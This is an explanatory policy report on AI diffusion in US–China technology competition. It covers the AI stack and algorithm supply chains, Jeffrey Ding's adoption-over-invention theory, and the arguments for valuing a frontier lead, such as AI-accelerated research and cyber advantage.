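# AI diffusion in US–China technology competition

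## What is AI diffusion, and what lies between a chip and a user?

AI diffusion is the spread of artificial intelligence into use, either within a country's economy or from its suppliers to users abroad. The United States and China compete over both diffusion and frontier capability, which is what the most capable AI models can do at a given moment. A better model is usually easier to sell, but a country could lead in one contest and trail in the other. Kennedy (2026) warns in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* that the United States could build the world's most advanced systems and still lose the global market.

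### Three meanings of one word

Writers on AI policy use "diffusion" for three different things, often without saying which.

Home adoption is the spread of AI through a country's own firms, hospitals, schools and offices. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes Chinese national programmes that aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, keeps improving and is put to use in almost every sector. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the spread of such technologies has mattered more to national power than inventing them first.

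Spread abroad is the movement of one country's AI products into other countries. Here the supplier's nationality is what matters. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), a student fellow's essay from Georgetown University, lists the channels: supply chains, standards bodies, cloud contracts, developer communities and public institutions. If a bank in Kenya builds its customer service on an American or Chinese model, it adds little to productivity in the United States or China, but the supplier gains a customer that may find it hard to switch.

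Leakage, the spread of capability to a rival, is the sense of diffusion that dominates export-control policy. An essay from the research institute Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI from anyone outside a small club of US allies. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set out to "regulate the global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large clusters of AI chips. Confusingly, it also used the word for something to promote, "responsible diffusion", which meant the use of AI and advanced chips by customers who raised no security concern.

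Some disputes about diffusion are therefore partly about what the word means. Masoud complains that Washington has treated diffusion as a matter of restriction, yet he accepts export controls where military uses are at stake. More adoption at home, more spread abroad and less leakage are compatible goals, and much of US policy is meant to serve all three.

The harder problem is leakage through sales abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), US officials worried that Chinese institutions were using overseas cloud services to reach chips they could not import. Even when a model is sold only as an online service, a competitor can collect its outputs and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Chan reports that Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese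 laboratories.

The categories also overlap in the statistics. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This use belongs in counts of both home adoption for the United States and spread abroad for China.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a doctor at a hospital outside the US and China asks an AI system to summarise a patient's record. Several organisations may help produce the summary, but the doctor will probably see the name of only one.

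The request begins in an application, the software on the doctor's screen. At UC San Diego Health, for example, the record system comes from Epic Systems. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes how the doctor stayed in Epic's software while its tool selected discharge summaries and physicians' notes, added one standard instruction, and used another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to produce the summary.

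An application usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another over a network and receives a reply. The request goes to an inference provider, a firm that runs models on its own or rented chips and sells the output. This is often the model's developer, but it can be another company. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, a study of AI advice on the dyes used in medical scans, tested the same Llama model, made by Meta, through a service called GroqCloud and on the researchers' own workstation, which had an Nvidia graphics card. The workstation setup did not need an inference provider.

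The next layer below the inference provider is the cloud, a business that rents out computing power, storage and networking. Its machines sit in a data centre, which needs land, electricity and an owner. The chips inside do the arithmetic. The summary then returns by the same route.

| Layer | What it contributes to the summary | Who may own it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gathers the notes, sends the request, displays the result | Epic Systems, a local software firm, the hospital itself |
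| Model | Turns the notes into a summary | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta; Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Inference provider | Runs the model and returns its output | The model's developer, a cloud company, a specialist host |
| Cloud | Rents out computing power, storage and networking | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |
| Data centre | Houses, powers and connects the machines | A cloud company, a national firm such as G42 of the United Arab Emirates, the hospital |
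| Chip | Performs the calculations | Designers such as Nvidia, AMD or Huawei; manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan or SMIC of China |

This set of layers is called the AI stack, and some analysts define it more broadly than others. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, counts eight layers in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*: critical raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models, connectivity, connected devices, and applications and services. The wider definition affects which country appears to be ahead, because American firms are strong in chips, cloud and models, whereas China has a powerful position in minerals, batteries, network equipment and devices. The narrower stack is enough to describe how a hospital gets a text summary, but it would leave out much of what goes into a hospital robot.

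The layers inside a single building can also have different owners. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three questions about a country's computing power: how much of it is on the country's territory, what nationality the data-centre owners are, and what nationality the chip vendors are. If our hospital's request goes to a data centre in its own capital that belongs to Microsoft and runs on Nvidia chips, the location is domestic, but the owner and the chip vendor are American. The three questions don't cover the model, which might be Chinese.

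### Training, inference and the release of a model

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, with selected data or with feedback on good and bad answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

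Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time somebody uses it. One summary needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took, but a popular service handles a great many requests. Reasoning models add to the load because they generate long intermediate steps before they answer. A country short of chips therefore struggles both to train the best models and to serve large numbers of users with the models it has. A model can be trained once, in one place, and then used wherever there is a copy of its weights and a machine big enough to run them.

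Who holds a copy depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", as Chan does in his testimony, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and process. Users can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it.

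Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. The developer can also no longer see what people do with those weights, or repair every copy. The host of a closed model can fix a fault for all customers at once, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it.

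The Swiss evaluation *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* notes that the best commercial models store or process data externally, which often conflicts with patient data protection, but that hospitals lack the computing equipment to run large models themselves. It tested six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on French-language records from a Swiss hospital, looking for one small enough to run on site. Some Japanese hospitals already use models on internal servers to help with medical documentation, according to the review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*. A hospital that does this is its own inference provider, cloud and data centre, though it still needs chips and depends on someone else to train the next version.

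With open weights, the hospital still depends on an outside provider if it has no suitable machines. It will rent the model from a host, which can raise prices or close the account just as the owner of a closed model can. But the hospital may be able to switch quickly to another host that offers the identical model. With a closed model, it can move only to a host that the developer has licensed, or to a different model.

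### The algorithm supply chain

The stack shows which ingredients a summary needs, but not who supplies whom, on what terms, or who could stop. Scholars use the idea of a supply chain to describe these relationships. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) defines algorithmic supply chains as those in which "several actors contribute towards the production, deployment, use, and functionality of AI technologies". Flows of data connect these actors. In US–China competition, the algorithm supply chain consists of the organisations that train, license, host and update an algorithm, and those that build products on it.

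A customer who calls a model through an API has put AI into its own product, and may describe the product as its own. But the provider controls the model, which runs on infrastructure that the provider owns or manages. The provider can change its terms of service or withdraw the service, and either would change the customer's application. A fault in the model affects every application that relies on it, and customers may not be able to tell where the fault came from.

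A large provider in these chains depends only slightly on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to operate without the provider's service. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this imbalance gives the provider power over the customer. They also show that one company can appear several times in the same chain. It might host the customer's application, supply computing power to the AI firm that the customer pays, and sell a further AI service to one of that firm's suppliers. A hospital could therefore be relying on a single company for services it thinks come from three.

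Cobbe and colleagues were writing about whom to hold accountable when an automated system causes harm, not about rivalry between states. In that rivalry, a company's power over its customers becomes a government's power only if the government can direct the company. This depends on law and politics, and can't be determined from the structure of the chain alone.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network of organisations linked by relationships such as supply, investment or ownership. Supply links run from the "upstream" supplier to the "downstream" user. A chokepoint occurs where a small number of organisations control a flow that many others need. Starting from 36 model developers, the researchers used automated searches and a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations.

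The map omits private contracts, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that its coverage is densest around the large model developers. Only six of their 36 starting points are Chinese, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not among them. The map is therefore a poor basis for comparing American and Chinese reach.

### Why the chip came first

US policy has worked mainly at the bottom of the stack. In October 2022, and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Chan judges that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term by limiting access to large-scale computing power. Chinese laboratories still stayed within months of the American leaders, probably through a mixture of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power overseas and distillation. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to close some of these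 gaps. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the change as one from a simple line around China and a few other countries to a set of rules on where chips could run and how firms could share AI capabilities. The Trump administration abandoned the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and planned to rescind it. By then analysts had a broader reason to look beyond chips. Rhodium Group argues that China, partly because of the export controls, has concentrated on deploying cheap open-weight models that come close to the frontier, and that a policy centred on the layers where America is strong will miss this. For example, a hospital in a third country can still download Qwen and run it on Nvidia cards it already owns.

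## Why might wide use matter more to national power than being first?

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes an influential argument for putting adoption ahead of invention. Ding explains how technological revolutions change which country leads the world economy by focusing on the decades after an invention, when ordinary firms learn to use technology that others may have invented. Most earlier explanations focus on the invention itself and the industries that grow up around it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* concludes that if Ding is even partly right, more federal money for research will not ultimately determine which superpower dominates the century.

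### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

In the rival account, leading-sector theory, a breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry that one country's firms come to dominate. While these firms have few competitors, they collect monopoly profits, which lift the country's growth above its rivals'. The advantage lasts only until other countries catch up, so a government that believes the theory will fund advanced research, train a small number of outstanding experts and try to stop the technology from leaking abroad. The usual example is Germany's rise in the late nineteenth century through its chemical industry, as the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen explain in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book in *Asia Policy*.

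Ding starts from general-purpose technologies, which improve steadily, have a wide range of uses, and become more valuable as people invent other things to go with them. One country can hardly monopolize all the innovations in something as basic as electricity or computing. Such a technology also does little for a national economy at first. A factory owner who replaces a steam engine with one large electric motor gains little until somebody redesigns the factory around many small ones, and every other industry has a similar problem. Productivity therefore rises late and across many sectors at once. The country whose firms adopt the technology most widely gains the most, regardless of who invented it.

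Ding argues that adoption is held back by a shortage of people, especially ordinary engineers who can fit the technology to a mill, a bank or a hospital. He calls the education and training systems that widen the pool of such engineers "skill infrastructure". In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says these systems relieve the talent shortage and help the people who develop the technology and the people who apply it share information, so that each side knows what the other needs.

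The two accounts imply different patterns in the historical record. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the doctoral thesis in which Ding first set out the theory at length, compares them on timing, the phase in which a country gains its advantage, and the breadth of growth.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When growth arrives | Soon after the breakthrough | After a long delay |
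| How a country gets ahead | It dominates innovation in a new industry and collects the profits | It adopts the technology across its whole economy |
| Where growth appears | In a few industries, with some spillover | In many sectors |
| Which institutions help | Elite research and close ties among firms in key industries | Broad engineering education and links between developers and users |

### Three industrial revolutions

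Ding's thesis emphasizes the role of iron, which went into machinery for many trades, in Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution. The leading-sector account instead credits the profits of cotton textiles, the obvious leading sector, but Ding's thesis stresses that British growth surged later than a cotton boom would imply. Britain's advantage was a large supply of competent mechanics. Its mechanics' institutes held lectures at night, and its trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. Ding does not claim that this fully explains British power. He told a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he is asking only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did.

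Germany had the celebrated chemists in the second industrial revolution, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable manufacture, which means making parts so uniform that any one of them will fit. The same kinds of machine could cut parts for rifles, sewing machines or bicycles, so an improvement in one industry was useful in others. American institutions also did more to widen the pool of average mechanical engineers. Wei and Solingen report Ding's finding that even in chemicals, the United States gained by scaling up basic processes across many industries. Ding uses the case to show that a country can take the economic lead without making the most famous discoveries.

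Japan never overtook the United States as economic leader, although under the leading-sector account it should have. By the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many prominent commentators expected Japan to threaten America's economic lead, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. In Ding's comparison, Japan's total factor productivity (the part of output not explained by extra labour and capital) grew about as fast as America's in the industries that made information technology but fell far behind in those that used it intensively. The United States had trained many more people in computing, largely through computer science degrees.

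David Kang, who studies East Asian international relations, thinks there is a simpler explanation for Japan. It had far fewer people than the United States, so to match the size of the American economy it would have had to produce much more per person, three times as much by Kang's estimate. Ding's reply puts Japan's population at about half the American figure, which would make it roughly twice as much. Ding answers that he measures power by a combination of economic size and efficiency, and that Japan was a serious challenger on this measure, since in the early 1990s its output per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%.

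Ding's reply refutes the idea that Japan was never a serious contender, but his better answer to Kang is the difference between industries. Population can explain why Japan's economy stayed smaller than America's, but not why Japanese productivity kept up in industries that made computers and fell behind in those that used them. Kang's other suggestion, that Japan grew complacent and put off economic reform, is harder to dismiss. Firms under little pressure to change may also be slow to computerise, in which case weak diffusion would be as much a symptom of Japan's trouble as a cause.

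### Can three cases carry the theory?

Ding can't add more cases, because by some counts there have been only three industrial revolutions. He does check each one against the alternative explanations that foreign threats push states to innovate and that different types of capitalism suit different types of technology. But Britain, the United States and Japan differed from their rivals in many ways besides the training of engineers, and with only three comparisons, a factor that nobody has thought of could easily have mattered too.

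Deciding which technology to follow is also difficult. The reviewer Daniel Drezner complains that Ding's theory works only in retrospect, since nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He is making a point about policy, but the problem also affects the history. Ding's thesis lists iron and steam as candidates for both Britain's leading sectors and its general-purpose technologies. If the same technology can count as either, the comparison depends a good deal on the historian's choice. The differences in timing and breadth help distinguish the two accounts even when they concern the same invention.

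Japan seems the strongest of the three cases because the two accounts make opposite predictions about it, and Japan did not become the economic leader. Wei and Solingen also single it out, noting that Japan dominated the technology without spreading it at home. A country with an early monopoly might be expected to do both, which would make the two theories hard to separate. Still, the case is better evidence against the leading-sector account than for Ding's whole mechanism. It shows that dominating new industries was not enough, but it does not establish that engineering education was what Japan lacked.

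### Is education the cause?

Ding's critics press him hardest on this link. Wei and Solingen want him to specify beforehand which institutions train people effectively, rather than infer that institutions were good because a technology spread. Ding concedes that he does not give precise configurations. He says the institutions changed form from one revolution to the next, from night lectures to university degrees, but always served to broaden and systematise the engineering knowledge that a technology required. This is a reasonable position for a historian, but it weakens the test. Any country that adopted a technology widely must have trained people to use it somehow, so Ding will nearly always be able to find an institution that served this function.

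Causation could also run the other way, because firms that adopt computers need programmers, and colleges respond by opening courses. The book's statistical chapter partly addresses the problem by examining whether better training in software engineering goes with wider computerisation across a broad sample of countries, rather than a handful of great powers. Wei and Solingen see this as a check on whether the theory generalises. The test is useful for judging whether skills lead to adoption. It is much less useful for judging whether adoption leads to world leadership, because most countries in such a sample had no realistic prospect of overtaking the United States, however widely they adopted computers.

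Ding also cites other researchers' statistics in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). One study found that research spending and patenting rates, two standard measures of innovation, tracked later changes in productivity less well than measures of how widely information about new products and processes circulated. Another estimated that 93% of productivity increases in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. That figure supports the general point that absorbing other people's ideas matters, but it is weaker evidence about the United States or China, since a small rich country will naturally get most of its knowledge from elsewhere.

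Ding's own work also names causes other than education. His Senate testimony lists trade openness and institutions that encourage technology transfer alongside human capital. He told China Leadership Monitor that the Soviet Union could pioneer innovations but failed to spread them because it lacked decentralised, market-based institutions, and he did not mention a shortage of engineers. The evidence is consistent with the claim that a country needs a broad base of engineers to adopt a general-purpose technology quickly, but it doesn't show that training more of them will be enough.

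Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics, so it doesn't explain why some governments build these institutions and others do not. Ding tentatively answers that diffusion gives many firms and workers a small gain each, while a policy favouring one industry benefits a smaller, more concentrated group. He also suggests that decentralised science and technology systems may respond better to changing demand for skills. He leaves both ideas for others to investigate.

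### The diffusion deficit

A country has what Ding calls a "diffusion deficit" when it is good at producing new technology but much worse at spreading it. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) develops the idea through the examples of the United States before the First World War and the Soviet Union after the Second. Measures of innovation made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, and Ding argues that they now do the same for China.

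His main evidence in the Senate testimony comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. Ding sorted these indicators into two groups himself and averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower number is better. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group consists of indicators that he judged to correlate strongly with the capacity to spread advances, such as links between businesses and universities.

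| | Innovation indicators | Diffusion indicators |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

The United States and China rank less than two places apart on innovation but about twenty apart on diffusion. The United States also drops 15 places from innovation to diffusion, which suggests that part of the pattern isn't specific to China. An indicator based on a country's three best universities or firms favours large countries, because they are more likely to have three excellent ones. Links between business and universities don't improve with size in the same way. China's drop of 33 places is more than twice America's, so size can't explain all of it, but some of China's deficit may come from how the indicators work.

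Other choices in the exercise matter too. Links between universities and firms could plausibly count as a strength in innovation, and a plain average of rankings treats a fall from 5th to 15th as equal to a fall from 75th to 85th. The exercise also measures science and technology in general, without singling out AI. In the roundtable, the historian Victor Seow raises a broader version of this worry, asking what counts as successful uptake and by whose metrics. He notes that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice.

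Ding does not rely on the index alone. His testimony adds several figures that are closer to AI:

- China ranked 83rd in the world on a United Nations agency's 2017 index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States.
- In 2018 more than 85% of American firms on average had adopted cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate.
- In 2020–2021 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. China had 29.
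- From 2015 to 2019 American researchers produced more than twice as many AI papers with authors from both industry and universities.

The cloud figure is probably the most informative, since a firm that rents no computing power will find it harder to use most AI services. The count of universities is a less direct measure because it concerns research, and a college can train good engineers even if none of its staff publish at a major conference. Ding uses this count because raw numbers of Chinese computer science graduates don't reflect the quality of their education.

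China's public spending fits the same pattern. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to a congressional commission on China, reports that in 2018 the country spent a smaller share of its output on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research and development. The education ministry had approved a new university major in AI that year, and Ding thought it was too early to judge the results. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he also names regulatory obstacles as a cause of the gap.

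Ding acknowledges that China spread high-speed rail and mobile payments very successfully, but he treats them as exceptions. Rail fits his view that central direction can work for some technologies but not for general-purpose ones, which small and medium-sized businesses have to adopt for their own reasons. Mobile payments fit it less well, because they needed huge numbers of small shops to adopt them. Kang also cites a figure from Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising productivity. An economy that was poor at absorbing technology would probably not have achieved that, although catching up with old technology may be easier than adopting new technology.

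All these figures are now old. Ding also told the Senate in 2023, quoting an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that Chinese language models trailed the leaders by years, not months. By 2026 Chan was describing a gap of months. Ding's judgement was about the frontier, so its failure does not refute the diffusion deficit, and a smaller gap there might even widen the deficit. But it is a reason to treat the adoption figures as a record of where China started. Ding restated the argument in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), but was more guarded in an April 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025). He still saw a deficit, mainly because many Chinese companies did not use cloud services, but he said it was too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale.

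### Is AI like electricity?

The theory applies to AI only if AI is a general-purpose technology. In China Leadership Monitor, Ding compares AI with electric vehicles, an industry that China leads. Advances in AI are changing electric vehicles, for example by predicting when parts need maintenance, but advances in electric vehicles are not changing AI. In reply to Drezner, Ding also cites attempts to identify general-purpose technologies early, including one by the researcher Sergio Petralia that counts how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. These methods can show that AI has unusually many uses, but not how much it will add to productivity. Drezner thinks the value of spreading it remains unclear.

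Even if AI does qualify, it may spread differently from machine tools or computers. Ding expects several decades to pass between the first innovation and an effect on the whole economy, as happened before. But a firm can use a hosted model over its existing network, without buying new machines. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and might drive its own diffusion. This seems the most serious doubt about the historical analogy. Ding's mechanism depends on a shortage of engineers, which slows adoption, and AI that can do engineering work may relieve that shortage. If so, broad education would matter less than it did for electricity, and access to computing power and good models would matter more.

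At least some delay seems likely. Somebody had to build the software that passed patients' notes to the model at UC San Diego, and hospitals, banks and factories also have to change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The lag will probably be shorter than electricity's, but how much shorter is a guess. Ding's main conclusion could still hold if the lag is short, and differences in adoption between the two countries would then show up in economic growth sooner.

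### What kind of power the theory concerns

Ding's theory explains how adopting a technology at home makes a country's own firms more productive, so his historical cases give little support to the claim that a country grows powerful by getting foreigners to use its AI. Wei and Solingen touch on the international side when they ask whether dependence on foreign platforms or standards could create bottlenecks. For example, a country might adopt AI faster than any other but still run it on chips, clouds and models that another government can restrict.

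At the start of his Senate testimony, Ding limited his argument to a country's ability to exploit new technology and grow faster than its rivals over the long run. The argument has less bearing on prestige, control of global supply chains and military power, where he accepts that measures of innovation may rightly come first. He still thinks diffusion matters to armed forces, since a military can be the first to field an advanced system and then take years to get it to most of its units. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe find that electricity's effect on militaries was broad and slow, and favoured countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. They expect something similar from AI. Their argument is about the general transformation of armed forces, so it leaves open whether a single AI capability could give one side a decisive advantage much sooner.

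## When would being first matter more than wide use?

Ding's argument assumes that a country can acquire a technology it did not invent and has time to put it to use. The case for putting the frontier first is that rivals may not have that time with AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, makes this case at length. It divides the US–China competition into four fronts (model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience) and ranks intelligence first. The company would gain commercially from several of the measures it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. But people outside AI companies hold the view too. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump in September 2026 rejected a slowdown in AI development on the grounds that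 "whoever wins AI wins".

The case for being first rests on three arguments. AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. A new model could give its owner a military or cyber advantage before anyone else can match it. And the best model might win users everywhere, in which case diffusion would follow capability.

### Could a small lead grow?

Anthropic reasons that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better training methods and builds a better model, which then does part of the research for the next one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the most extreme scenario Anthropic has published, in which AI develops its own successors and only computing power limits the pace.

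For a lead to grow in this way, AI has to speed up the whole research process, not just parts of it, and the gains must not disappear as new ideas become harder to find. The leader also needs something its rival can't copy. If Chinese laboratories follow the same accelerating path six months later, the lead stays at six months. It grows only if American laboratories speed up more than Chinese ones do.

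Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The 26% is a share of the work, so it is weak evidence of speed. A company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and still spend as long waiting for training runs and human decisions.

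METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks. It published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and that Anthropic's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants.

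METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. The result is still higher than some informed observers had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

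Google DeepMind's evidence is weaker. In October, based on a survey of 12 senior staff, it reported no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the details. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant.

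At the end of November, however, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, credited the company's faster progress to AI that helps develop later models. The effect he described may have been too small to detect in October, and Google had released more models by the time he spoke. But an executive's interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, particularly when the company is competing for customers.

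AI has therefore probably sped up research substantially at one American company and less clearly at another. These findings don't show that the American lead over China is growing. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts that lead at six to nine months and calls this view "pretty consistent" even as new Chinese models have appeared.

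METR linked the speed-up to models Anthropic had not released, which is the best evidence that the leader has something its rivals lack. Rivals can't use or distil a model they have no access to. But Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use released American models to speed up their own research, so followers get some of the same benefit later.

### What six months is worth

Even if the lead stays at six months, it can become more valuable. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, measured by the time a person would need. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. If it doubles every *d* months, a six-month lead lets the leader's model complete tasks 2^(6/*d*) times as long as the follower's. The table assumes that the follower's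 best model can complete a ten-hour task, and its 12-month and two-month doubling times are hypothetical.

| Task length doubles every | Leader's advantage | Leader's longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 14 hours |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 28 hours |
| 2 months | 8 times | 80 hours |

Both countries progress at the same pace in each row. Suppose instead that the leader starts six months ahead and doubles its pace for a year, while the follower's pace stays the same. During that year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the follower makes 12 months' worth. The follower would then need 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's year-end position.

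The ability to do longer tasks is more valuable only for some uses. A bank that wants its letters summarised gains nothing from a model that can work for 80 hours. But if breaking into a well-defended network takes 60 hours of skilled work, an attacker could do it with the leader's model but not the follower's.

### Military and cyber advantage

Ding and Dafoe found that electricity changed armed forces slowly. Anthropic expects frontier AI to change them faster, and argues in *2028* that a government could within weeks deploy a new capability for targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones. Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons.

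A temporary lead is most useful when its owner can exploit it at once and the results last after rivals catch up. Cyber operations fit this description well because an attacker can work over existing networks without new equipment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes will still protect users when China has an equally good model. An attacker who had such a model first could also break into a power company's network and stay hidden there after rivals caught up.

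But Firefox became safer because its developers had the model and made the repairs. So the defensive value of a lead depends on some diffusion, at least to the people who maintain important software.

The argument is less convincing for military power in general. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should stop mattering. Anthropic itself gives the example that the Chinese military has reportedly deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If so, a model somewhat behind the American leaders is good enough for at least some military purposes.

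### Does the best model win the market?

Anthropic calls model capability a primary driver of adoption and global distribution. This would make a separate diffusion policy largely unnecessary if users notice differences in quality, can switch easily, and care more about quality than about price or control. According to Mint, Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that people had been willing to switch platforms once they found a better option. The leading companies' growth also supports the argument. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion.

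Price also matters. In August, Willison (2026) highlighted a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Kavukcuoglu singled out Neon, a Gemini model he described as a balance between performance and cost. Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely models are used when some are free to download, since a company that runs Qwen on its own machines may pay Alibaba nothing.

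Easy switching helps the leader win customers with a better model, but it also lets them leave for the next one. To keep them after rivals catch up, a supplier needs lock-in, which usually comes from being built into their systems. Anthropic partly accepts this, warning that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting nearly equal ones faster at home and selling cheap, subsidised AI abroad.

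### How long can a lead last?

All three arguments are weaker if followers catch up quickly. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, written in 2023, predicted that the West would lose its leads through published research, hiring, espionage and open-source models. It also predicted that China would make chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's within a year or two. The chip prediction was too optimistic about China, at least on volume. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The prediction about models has held up better.

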